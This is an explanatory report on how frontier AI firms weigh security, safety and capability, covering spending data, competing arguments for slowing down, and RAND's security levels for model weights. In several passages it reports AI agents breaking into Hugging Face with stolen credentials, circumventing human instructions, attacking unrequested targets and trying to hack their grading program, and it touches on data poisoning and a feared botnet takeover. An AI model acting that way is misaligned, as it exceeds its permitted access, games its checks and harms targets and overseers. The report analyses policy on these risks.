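# Security, safety and capability: how AI firms set their priorities

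## What do security, safety and capability mean, and what does a firm divide among them?

A frontier firm is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the main examples. Such a firm does capability work, which is the research, engineering and training that let its models do more. It also does safety work to keep the models from causing harm, and security work to keep outsiders from stealing or altering what it has built. All three draw on the same engineers, chips and time, so the firm has to decide how to divide them. Critics have argued for years that capability work gets too large a share, and during 2026 some heads of firms began to say in public that safety and security needed time to catch up. Defenders of speed answer that a firm that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops.

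### Theft, tampering and accidents

In *Why Security Comes First*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "security" to mean that nobody can steal the technology or tamper with it, and "safety" to mean the absence of accidents. The obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, because whoever copies them has the model. Thieves may also want the firm's code and research secrets. Tampering includes planting examples in the training data to make the finished model misbehave.

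Brundage calls the split a simplification, and some cases fall outside it. When a paying customer uses a model to plan a crime, for example, that is neither theft nor an accident. In its wider and more usual sense, safety work includes safeguards against such misuse, alignment (making a system behave in line with human values and intentions), tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of models in use.

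Other cases involve both security and safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. This was a security breach for Hugging Face but mainly a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own agents had circumvented human instructions.

Public debate rarely distinguishes security from safety. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It planned to use the time for work that included stronger protection for model weights, which is security, and better alignment, which is safety. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes one reason for both, the company's wish to "hold ourselves to a higher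 standard of safety". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports in its headline that 100 staff are moving to "safety work", but its text describes more than 100 moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Some of the staff the headline counts under safety may therefore be working on security.

### Staff, compute and time

Skilled people are hard to divide because many of them could do either kind of work. Mathur reports that when Anthropic first reinforced its safety and security projects in 2026, it took dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results, and inference is the running of finished models for users.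 These teams make models more capable and deliver them to customers, so each transfer left fewer people for that work. Anthropic told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, an account of the company's draft prospectus.

Compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, is scarce across the industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' planned capital spending on AI in 2026 at nearly $700 billion and judged that even this would not meet demand. An hour of chip time used for a safety experiment is unavailable for capability experiments or for serving paying customers. Discussions of safety versus capability tend to overlook customers, but a firm short of chips might cut the compute for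 both kinds of research to keep its product running.

Unlike with the other two, a firm cannot buy more calendar time. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to twelve months. Firms also face commercial pressure to move quickly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to remain competitive.

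The activities also need these resources in different proportions. Anthropic itself cautions that safety research usually takes less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A firm could therefore employ many safety researchers and still use only a small share of its chips for safety. Security requires engineers and special facilities, and it also takes up researchers' time if they have to work inside restricted systems.

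### Where the money goes

Most of a frontier firm's money goes on compute. The research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures that the news site The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI takes to be the compute bill for research and development (R&D). A gross margin of 40% means that serving customers took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI assigns to inference. The remaining $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else, which Epoch AI could not separate using the available data.

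Two much smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and these show how much each spent on staff. The percentages below are shares of each firm's total expenses, calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
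| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | within the staff figure | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic was too low. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on the draft prospectus, gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's two compute items come fairly close to that, at $6.8 billion in total. Most of the difference is in other costs, which were $5.3 billion according to Reuters and $2.9 billion in Epoch AI's estimate. One likely reason is that Epoch AI had to start from a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which excludes some operating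 expenses.

OpenAI seems to divide its spending similarly, though the evidence is thinner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a 2025 statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. It lists costs of $34 billion. Close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, though some of that money may have bought other things. Spending has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

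None of these cost categories is called safety or security. Safety researchers' salaries are counted under staff and their experiments under R&D compute, just like those of capability researchers. The accounts therefore show total spending but very little about how it is divided among security, safety and capability.

Training the models that a firm releases accounts for only part of its R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that part at three firms. For each released model, they divided the number of calculations its training required by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency. They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. Final training runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The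 shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its Hailuo video models. The estimates have wide error bars, but all three shares are well under half.

The rest pays for finding out what to train. Firms run experiments at many scales, generate artificial training data, test ideas that mostly fail and train models that they never release. If most of the money buys knowledge of what works, then a rival who obtains that knowledge could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost, as Denain and Wu point out. A firm that guards only its weights would therefore leave much of its investment exposed. A firm that postpones pretraining delays one expensive step, but most of its capability research can continue unless it also restricts its experiments.

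### What "priority" can mean

People who want a firm to make safety or security its priority may want different things. Some want a larger share of the firm's staff, compute or money to go to that work. Shares can be measured and compared, at least in principle, and a firm can raise one without slowing down if its total budget is growing fast enough.

A condition, by contrast, commits the firm not to proceed with some piece of capability work until it has met a stated standard, however many or few resources that takes. Firms set such conditions in frontier safety policies, their published rules on which safeguards they must have before they train or release more capable models. Anthropic also set a condition in November 2026, when it raised the standards it had to meet before pretraining its next model, then moved the start from November to January to give itself time to meet them. A condition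 can stop work indefinitely if the firm never meets the standard, or require nothing extra if the firm would have met it anyway.

Priority can also mean an order in time. Brundage puts security first partly in this sense, because secure chips and data centres take longer to build than the gap between two generations of models, though he would prefer firms to work on safety at the same time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes another case, a 14-day wait that Anthropic announced before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The company meant the wait to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next step. A waiting period sets when this research may begin, but does not by itself require the model to pass a test.

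A firm can give safety a high priority in one of these senses and a low priority in another. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week of July 2026, which looks like a low priority if priority means a share of resources. But four months later the company delayed its next model for at least six weeks until its safeguards were better, so safety looks like a high priority if the word means a condition for release. Conversely, a firm could put a fifth of its researchers on safety and still release a model on schedule with half the tests unfinished.

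Some proposals combine the meanings by having a condition trigger a change in the shares of resources. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety and security can keep up. Pacing begins with a threshold for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a firm crosses it, incentives should lead the firm to shift resources from the riskiest research towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

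The law can be vaguer than any of this, requiring a company to balance several interests without setting a share, a condition or an order for them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI.

### Work that counts twice

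Some work serves both safety and capability, which makes firms' priorities hard to measure. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the firm then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described alignment as making systems do what humans request, and described this method as one that firms use to improve AI and make it safer. A model that does what the user asked is less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and it is also a much better product.

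Tests can also have two uses. An evaluation of how well a model can break into computers helps developers detect a danger, and it gives them a score they could try to raise.

A firm that reports a safety share therefore needs a rule for counting mixed work, and the choice of rule can change the result substantially. Suppose a firm uses 80 units of compute purely for capability, 5 purely for safety and 15 for work that advances both equally. Its safety share is 5% if it counts the mixed work as capability, 12.5% if it splits that work evenly and 20% if it counts it as safety. Anthropic published its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and used the strictest of these rules. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability when it served both purposes equally,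 and called its figures conservative for that reason.

Sorting work by its purpose relies on the firm's account of its own motives. Another rule would count as safety only the work that a firm interested only in profit would have skipped. This rule comes closest to measuring what a firm gives up for safety, and it would exclude most training in following instructions, but it requires guessing how an imaginary firm would behave.

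The total against which a firm measures the share is also unsettled. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. That definition would exclude safety research that improves no capability, but Anthropic counts its safety research as part of AI R&D. Anthropic's count may leave out security, since the examples Infobae gives of the safety work in it are alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluation.

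Security spending is hard to count. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters that are meant to make its model weights harder to steal, and it will train and run its most sensitive models on them. It would have had to pay for the chips in an ordinary data centre too, so only the extra cost of the restricted clusters counts as security spending. To calculate that, the firm would have to know what ordinary clusters would have cost.

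## Should a firm put security before capability?

Brundage considers security the highest priority in AI policy, more urgent even than safety. He wrote shortly before Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025 and hoped the new administration would take up the issue. His argument has four premises, which together are more relevant to whether security should come before safety than to whether it should come before capability.

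### Brundage's premises

Brundage's argument starts with how long it takes to build good security. Drawing on interviews with staff at frontier firms, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that the firms were years away from being able to keep out well-resourced attackers from countries such as China and Russia, even with a serious effort. Brundage hopes they overestimated the time needed, as people in 2020 did with Covid vaccines, but he admits he has little basis for this. If they are right, a firm that starts working on security only once its models are dangerous will leave them poorly protected for several years.

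Brundage also argues that nobody can govern a technology that others can steal. A law can require the firm that trained a model to test it, monitor its users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Those requirements don't bind a thief, who can also remove the safeguards. A firm also cannot make a system controllable while attackers are poisoning its training data. Brundage accepts that giving everyone access to a technology is sometimes good, but he wants society to have the option of withholding it.

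How much a theft matters depends on what the thief could have built or obtained without it. If a Chinese developer is nine months behind the best American firm, stolen weights save it about nine months. The loss is serious if models gain a dangerous ability during those months, and modest otherwise. Stolen research secrets could do more lasting damage, because they help with later models too.

The third premise is that a firm bears most of the burden of protecting its models, including any slowdown in its research, while a theft may harm a whole country or the world. Suppose a theft would cost the firm $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $500 million security programme would cut the chance of a theft from 20% to 10%. The programme would save the firm an expected $200 million, less than its price, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it. It would save the firm and everyone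 else together an expected $2.2 billion, more than four times its price. These figures are invented, but Brundage gives reasons to think real firms face the same problem. A firm with lax security may never discover a theft, and if it does, the public may never hear of it, so nobody can penalise the firm.

Firms do have selfish reasons to keep secrets. In his essay *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, recommends protecting research findings because they keep the company near the lead. He expects this to be difficult, since many findings fit into a few sentences and departing employees will remember them. But keeping secrets from a competitor takes less security than keeping them from a foreign intelligence service, and Brundage doubts that firms' own incentives will lead them to the higher standard. He thinks firms have somewhat better incentives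 for safety, though he concedes he has not compared the two properly.

Finally, Brundage thinks firms can automate safety research later more easily than they can automate security. A reasonably safe model can help make its successor safer, for example by improving the way the firm trains it. Secure chips and data centres have to be physically built, and security clearances take time. This argument assumes that the model doing the safety research is already trustworthy enough for the job. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 give some reason to doubt that. A firm that put off safety, expecting to automate it, might find it had no model it could trust with the work.

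These arguments support putting security before capability only if nothing can make building secure facilities as quick as developing new models. A firm could then keep the two in step only by slowing the models. Brundage does not make this argument. He accepts some delays, expects better security to help the United States keep its lead, and wants firms to act together so that none loses by moving first. His premises give a firm good reason to start on security immediately, but they justify holding back a model only if its theft would do great harm and the firm cannot yet protect it.

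### Carlsmith's model of safe development

A parallel argument for safety uses a model from Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which compares two points on a scale of AI capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed. Its safety range extends to the most powerful system it could develop and deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

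Three things help a developer keep frontier capabilities within the range it can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range, and capability restraint slows or stops the frontier's advance. Risk evaluation measures and forecasts danger, so the developer can judge whether capabilities are still within the range.

Suppose a firm's frontier is at 110 and its safety range ends at 100, in arbitrary units. The frontier advances by 5 a month and the range by 4, so the gap of 10 grows to 22 within a year. The table shows what different policies would do.

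| Policy | Frontier, per month | Safety range, per month | Time to close the gap | Frontier at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +5 | +4 | never | – |
| Halt capability work | 0 | +4 | 2.5 months | 110 |
| Slow capability work | +2 | +4 | 5 months | 120 |
| Double safety progress | +5 | +8 | 3.3 months | 127 |
| Slow capability work and double safety progress | +2 | +8 | 1.7 months | 113 |

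A firm with competitors will naturally prefer faster safety research, because that option leaves it with the most capable model. But a firm can't double the pace of its safety researchers' discoveries just by deciding to, the way it can stop a training run tomorrow.

In practice, nobody can measure either number directly. In this example, a firm that overestimated its safety range by 10 would see no gap and would carry on. A thief who copies the weights reaches a frontier of 110 at once but does not acquire the firm's safety staff or monitoring, so the thief's safety range may be far lower. This is one reason for a firm to secure its models before it slows down for safety. Otherwise, someone else may steal them and continue from the same point during the pause.

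Racing makes the gap harder to close because it speeds up the frontier and slows safety research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write mainly about states. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. An actor races if its main aim in developing AI is to get there before others. Almost by definition, such an actor avoids any rule or voluntary limit that would slow it down. They argue that racing also undermines safety research, because haste leaves less room for caution and racers are willing to trade some safety for an advantage. If racing raised the frontier's monthly advance from 5 to 7 and cut that of the safety range from 4 to 3, the gap after a year would be 58 instead of 22.

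They also describe dangers that a wider safety range at one firm would not remove. For instance, a state that expected its rival to gain total dominance through AGI might start a war to prevent it, even if the rival's systems did exactly what their developers intended.

In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, challenges people who oppose slowing AI development. To the extent that they accept there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only if development slows significantly, he writes, their position amounts to a plan to die in those cases. His main demand is that society be able to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears, and he does not conclude that every firm should slow down now. He also warns that international limits could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that badly designed ones could cede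 ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive reached a similar position from a different starting point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had long tried to build AI carefully while succeeding commercially, but that investing in safety was no longer enough. He wrote that capability progress had to slow so that safety could keep up.

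Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was a speed-up of what Carlsmith calls the frontier. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he saw as a warning about the safety range. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

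He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become good subjects for study, and he believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

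The argument could also justify repeatedly postponing the slowdown. If better models make safety research more productive, a month of delay should achieve more in 2027 than in 2026. Amodei's forecast about botnets is a reason not to postpone, but it is his own estimate of how soon the danger will arrive, and he presents it as a worry. He also has to weigh the harm a slowdown could do by delaying cures. His father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

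Other critics find Amodei's proposal too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described the proposal as braking to about 50, but corrected that to 85 after Amodei published figures in November. Häggström wants to stop the car. The two disagree partly about risk evaluation, since slowing down helps much more if the driver will be able to see the edge in time than if nobody can tell where it is.

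### The case for staying at the frontier

Bowman gives the clearest version of the opposing argument. He writes that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. If it runs short of compute, botches a major training run or misses an important new method, it loses most of its chance to contribute. He therefore considers staying close to the frontier perhaps its top priority until AI can do most human jobs, on the condition that it still meets safety constraints, which may be very demanding. He also stresses that the essay makes no commitments on Anthropic's behalf.

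Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, first give two reasons why safety research might need strong models. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and strong models can do alignment research themselves. If this is right, the table above makes restraint look better than it is. For example, if a halt in capability work cut the monthly growth of the safety range from 4 to 1, because researchers no longer had new models to study or use, closing the gap would take 10 months instead of 2.5.

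The answer depends mainly on how quickly researchers use up what they can learn from existing models. Amodei's own essay calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which makes it hard to argue that researchers would run out within a few months. A firm that stopped training larger models could still study its existing ones and use them for safety research. Carlsmith points out that even a firm that dropped out of the race could continue doing safety research for others to use. However, its models would slowly become less relevant, and it would need a way to fund the work.

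The weaker firm's more immediate problem is money. Customers and investors are unlikely to keep paying billions of dollars a year for the compute of a company whose products fall far behind. Bowman wants safety methods that are cheap enough to deploy broadly, partly to keep Anthropic viable as a business. He worries about methods that work only inside the company under heavy expert monitoring, because they would leave the firm unable to sell what it had built.

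This argument assumes that powerful AI will arrive at about the same time even if a careful firm steps aside. Anthropic says in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it must prepare for the outcomes it expects. If the assumption is right, a careful firm gives up little by taking part. If its participation makes powerful AI arrive sooner, the loss is greater and falls on people who never chose it.

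### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that its example makes the whole industry safer. In what it calls a "race to the top", a leading firm shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and competition then pushes others to copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has seen customers and the media have similar effects.

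This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is the only source for it and he gives no figures. One recent case offers some independent support, though it also shows that rivals can copy a practice in a weaker form. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but observes that the firms have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

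*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) describes an earlier case that went worse. Anthropic had hoped its frontier safety policy would encourage similar policies at other firms. In February 2026 it suggested that this had not happened, and it dropped a rule that it should stop training stronger models if it could not control them. Anthropic thus adjusted its own policy to what other firms were doing, instead of raising their standards.

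Amodei acknowledges that leading the field speeds it up. Mowshowitz objects more sharply that Anthropic is pursuing both superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so in his view the safety gains don't make up for the acceleration. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) likewise accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. Settling the matter would require comparing the safety gained by Anthropic's example with the time lost to acceleration, and neither side has measured either.

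### Can a firm do safety from second place?

A more extreme version of the frontier argument circulated in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the heads or representatives of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Afterwards Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to one, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company said after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

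The quotation can't be traced further back than Calvin's list, which names no speaker for it and gives no surrounding words. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) quotes what Amodei told reporters outside the White House that day, and the closest line is that with cooperation "we can win safe". Still, Anthropic probably did say something like it. Amodei answered Calvin's list at length and, in Mowshowitz's summary, accepted that this item and two others "could have been handled better". He would more likely have disputed the quotation if it had been invented.

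In the same answer, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. But in a footnote to the November essay he wrote that, contrary to a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that a firm can race to the top from second place or joint first, and counts it against Anthropic's strategy.

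That is a fair reading of the footnote, though it covers only norm-setting. Amodei's two statements are compatible because a firm in second place can still be at the frontier. If the leading American firms are only a few months apart, the second-placed firm trains comparable models, competes for the same recruits and has strong systems to study. Bowman gives such a firm reasons to stay close, but none of them requires it to be first. By Amodei's own account, a leader that slowed down enough to become joint first would lose some influence but keep most of what it needs for safety work. Falling from second place to fifth could be very different, and the footnote doesn't address that.

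### Less careful rivals and China

When Anthropic dropped its rule on stopping training, it argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued. The argument holds if the firm that would pause is in fact more careful than its competitors and would have used its position to reduce the danger. But every firm can make the same argument about its competitors, and they cannot all be the most careful. Carlsmith says that races continue partly because developers expect their own AI to be safer than a competitor's.

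The international version is stronger because no government can regulate the whole field. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that alongside any slowdown he wants limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

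One reply is that most safety measures are too cheap to change the outcome of the race with China. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion mainly required firms to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the cost of the testing at about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train, or about 0.1%. People at AI firms told him that delay and complexity would bring the real cost closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands such as outside audits, and concluded that an American firm could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

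This works as a reply to the claim that any safety rule would lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown, which takes time directly. Anthropic's six-week delay is 12% to 23% of the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months, so the same delay by every American firm would use up a noticeable share of that lead.

Alexander describes China's strategy as staying close behind the United States, partly by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. If that is right, better security lengthens the American lead even when it slows research a little. Someone whose main concern is China should therefore want firms to put security ahead of some capability work, even if they wouldn't give safety the same priority.

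Carlsmith questions whether fear of a rival justifies rushing. The chance of human extinction might be 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if a rival country does. If the rival is certain to rush, rushing yourself lowers the risk and gives you more say over the world that follows. But if both countries hold back, the risk might be only 10%. Rushing alone would then add 40 percentage points, which few advantages could justify. So the objection depends on what China will do, and on whether American behaviour affects it. Carlsmith adds that mutual restraint fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

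The evidence on China's intentions is thin. Alexander thought in 2025 that China's leaders did not really believe in superintelligence and were focusing on using AI in factories, robots and weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote and that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If the first country could not, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable. A firm's executives can hardly settle these questions, but they assume answers to them whenever they cite China as a reason for speed.

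### How much time a lead can buy

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer that is ahead slows down to work on safety without falling behind. The chance to do this is the best reason for a careful firm to want to be first, but the firm needs a large enough lead and must be willing to slow down.

Leads between American firms are small. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader can delay by at most three months without losing its lead, and in practice by less, because it will want some margin. Whether that is useful depends on how hard the problem is. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is more than any single American firm's lead would allow. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter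 than that, so he concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement. He estimates that it makes little difference to the final danger which American firm is ahead.

Anthropic has given up some of its lead at least once. It had its first Mythos models, which were unusually good at hacking, in February 2026, but did not release them generally until June, after strengthening its safeguards. Until then it offered them to selected partners for cyberdefence. Amodei told Calvin that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He gave this estimate in a reply to critics, but the delay itself is documented. However, it was a delay in release, which reduces a firm's sales and market share but does not by itself stop the firm from using the model in its own research.

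Anthropic's rules also leave it room to keep its lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the most likely situation, in his view, is one in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with worse safety measures and lacks a "significant lead". He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead as long as it considered its own safeguards sufficiently better. A firm that slows down only when it is well ahead will seldom do so in an industry where large leads don't last. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026.

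Anthropic's rule is to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, might follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the rule a first small step, and 84 days is much shorter than the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk.

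## How well are the models protected, and what would stronger protection cost?

No firm can keep out every attacker, so a judgement of its security has to name the attackers it could stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) does this, and both Google DeepMind and the industry's critics now use its terms. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier firms and government, and defined five security levels. The levels cover only the theft of weights, not tampering or the theft of research secrets.

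### RAND's five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a standard cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal computers; encrypted transfers; outside security reviews |
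| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

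Layers of security are independent if an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the next. Even independent layers don't make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one route to the weights. A firm with excellent network defences can still lose its weights if somebody keeps a copy on a less protected machine.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 is a big change for researchers. At SL4, a firm has to assume that a state knows of software flaws nobody else has found, so it builds the most important protections into specialised hardware. It also has to cut the number of ways into the system until its staff can check every one. RAND expected this to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do.

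RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and firms would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND said developing and installing the missing measures might take significant time, and gave five years as an example rather than a forecast. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best efforts. A firm that completed the whole SL5 list could therefore plausibly claim, but not guarantee, that it was safe from such states.

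### Where the firms stand

The firms were far from SL5 when RAND published its scale. RAND's researchers listed eight urgent measures that frontier firms had not yet fully adopted, most of them feasible within about a year. These included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that most firms were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 but made this guess as an outsider.

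Later estimates are not much higher. Lisa Thiergart belongs to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that prepares the industry for SL5, the top security level. In *Security*, an undated talk, she estimated that most frontier firms were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. She added that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out. This is a personal estimate, and she noted that firms do not publish such information.

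Sources from 2026 describe how far away SL5 remains but do not rate each firm. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 available to firms by 2028 or 2029. If counted from 2024, RAND's five years would also end in 2029, so the timeline has not shortened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) claims, more pessimistically, that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, because only a government has the necessary legal powers and capabilities.

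### What the firms have promised

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* called early on for protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". In their frontier safety policies, the firms turn this aim into promises, each tied to a capability threshold, the point at which a model can do something dangerous enough to require better protection.

Zach Stein-Perlman compared three of these policies on AI Lab Watch. The table follows his reading, except for Google DeepMind's SL2 entry, which comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its row describes the earlier version.

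| Firm | Protection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "Critical" standard, which the firm had yet to define | Fully automated AI research, or the ability to attack well-defended targets without human help |
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 | A substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties |
| Google DeepMind | About SL3, then about SL4 | AI research with little human involvement, then with almost none |
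| Anthropic, earlier policy | Protection from state-level attackers, in a standard the firm had yet to specify | The ability to speed up AI progress dramatically |

OpenAI also had a "High" standard in force, which Stein-Perlman found too vague to check. He thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. The firm set a very high threshold for its Critical standard. One sign that a model had crossed it would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By then a thief would have had many chances to steal a model that was already speeding up research considerably.

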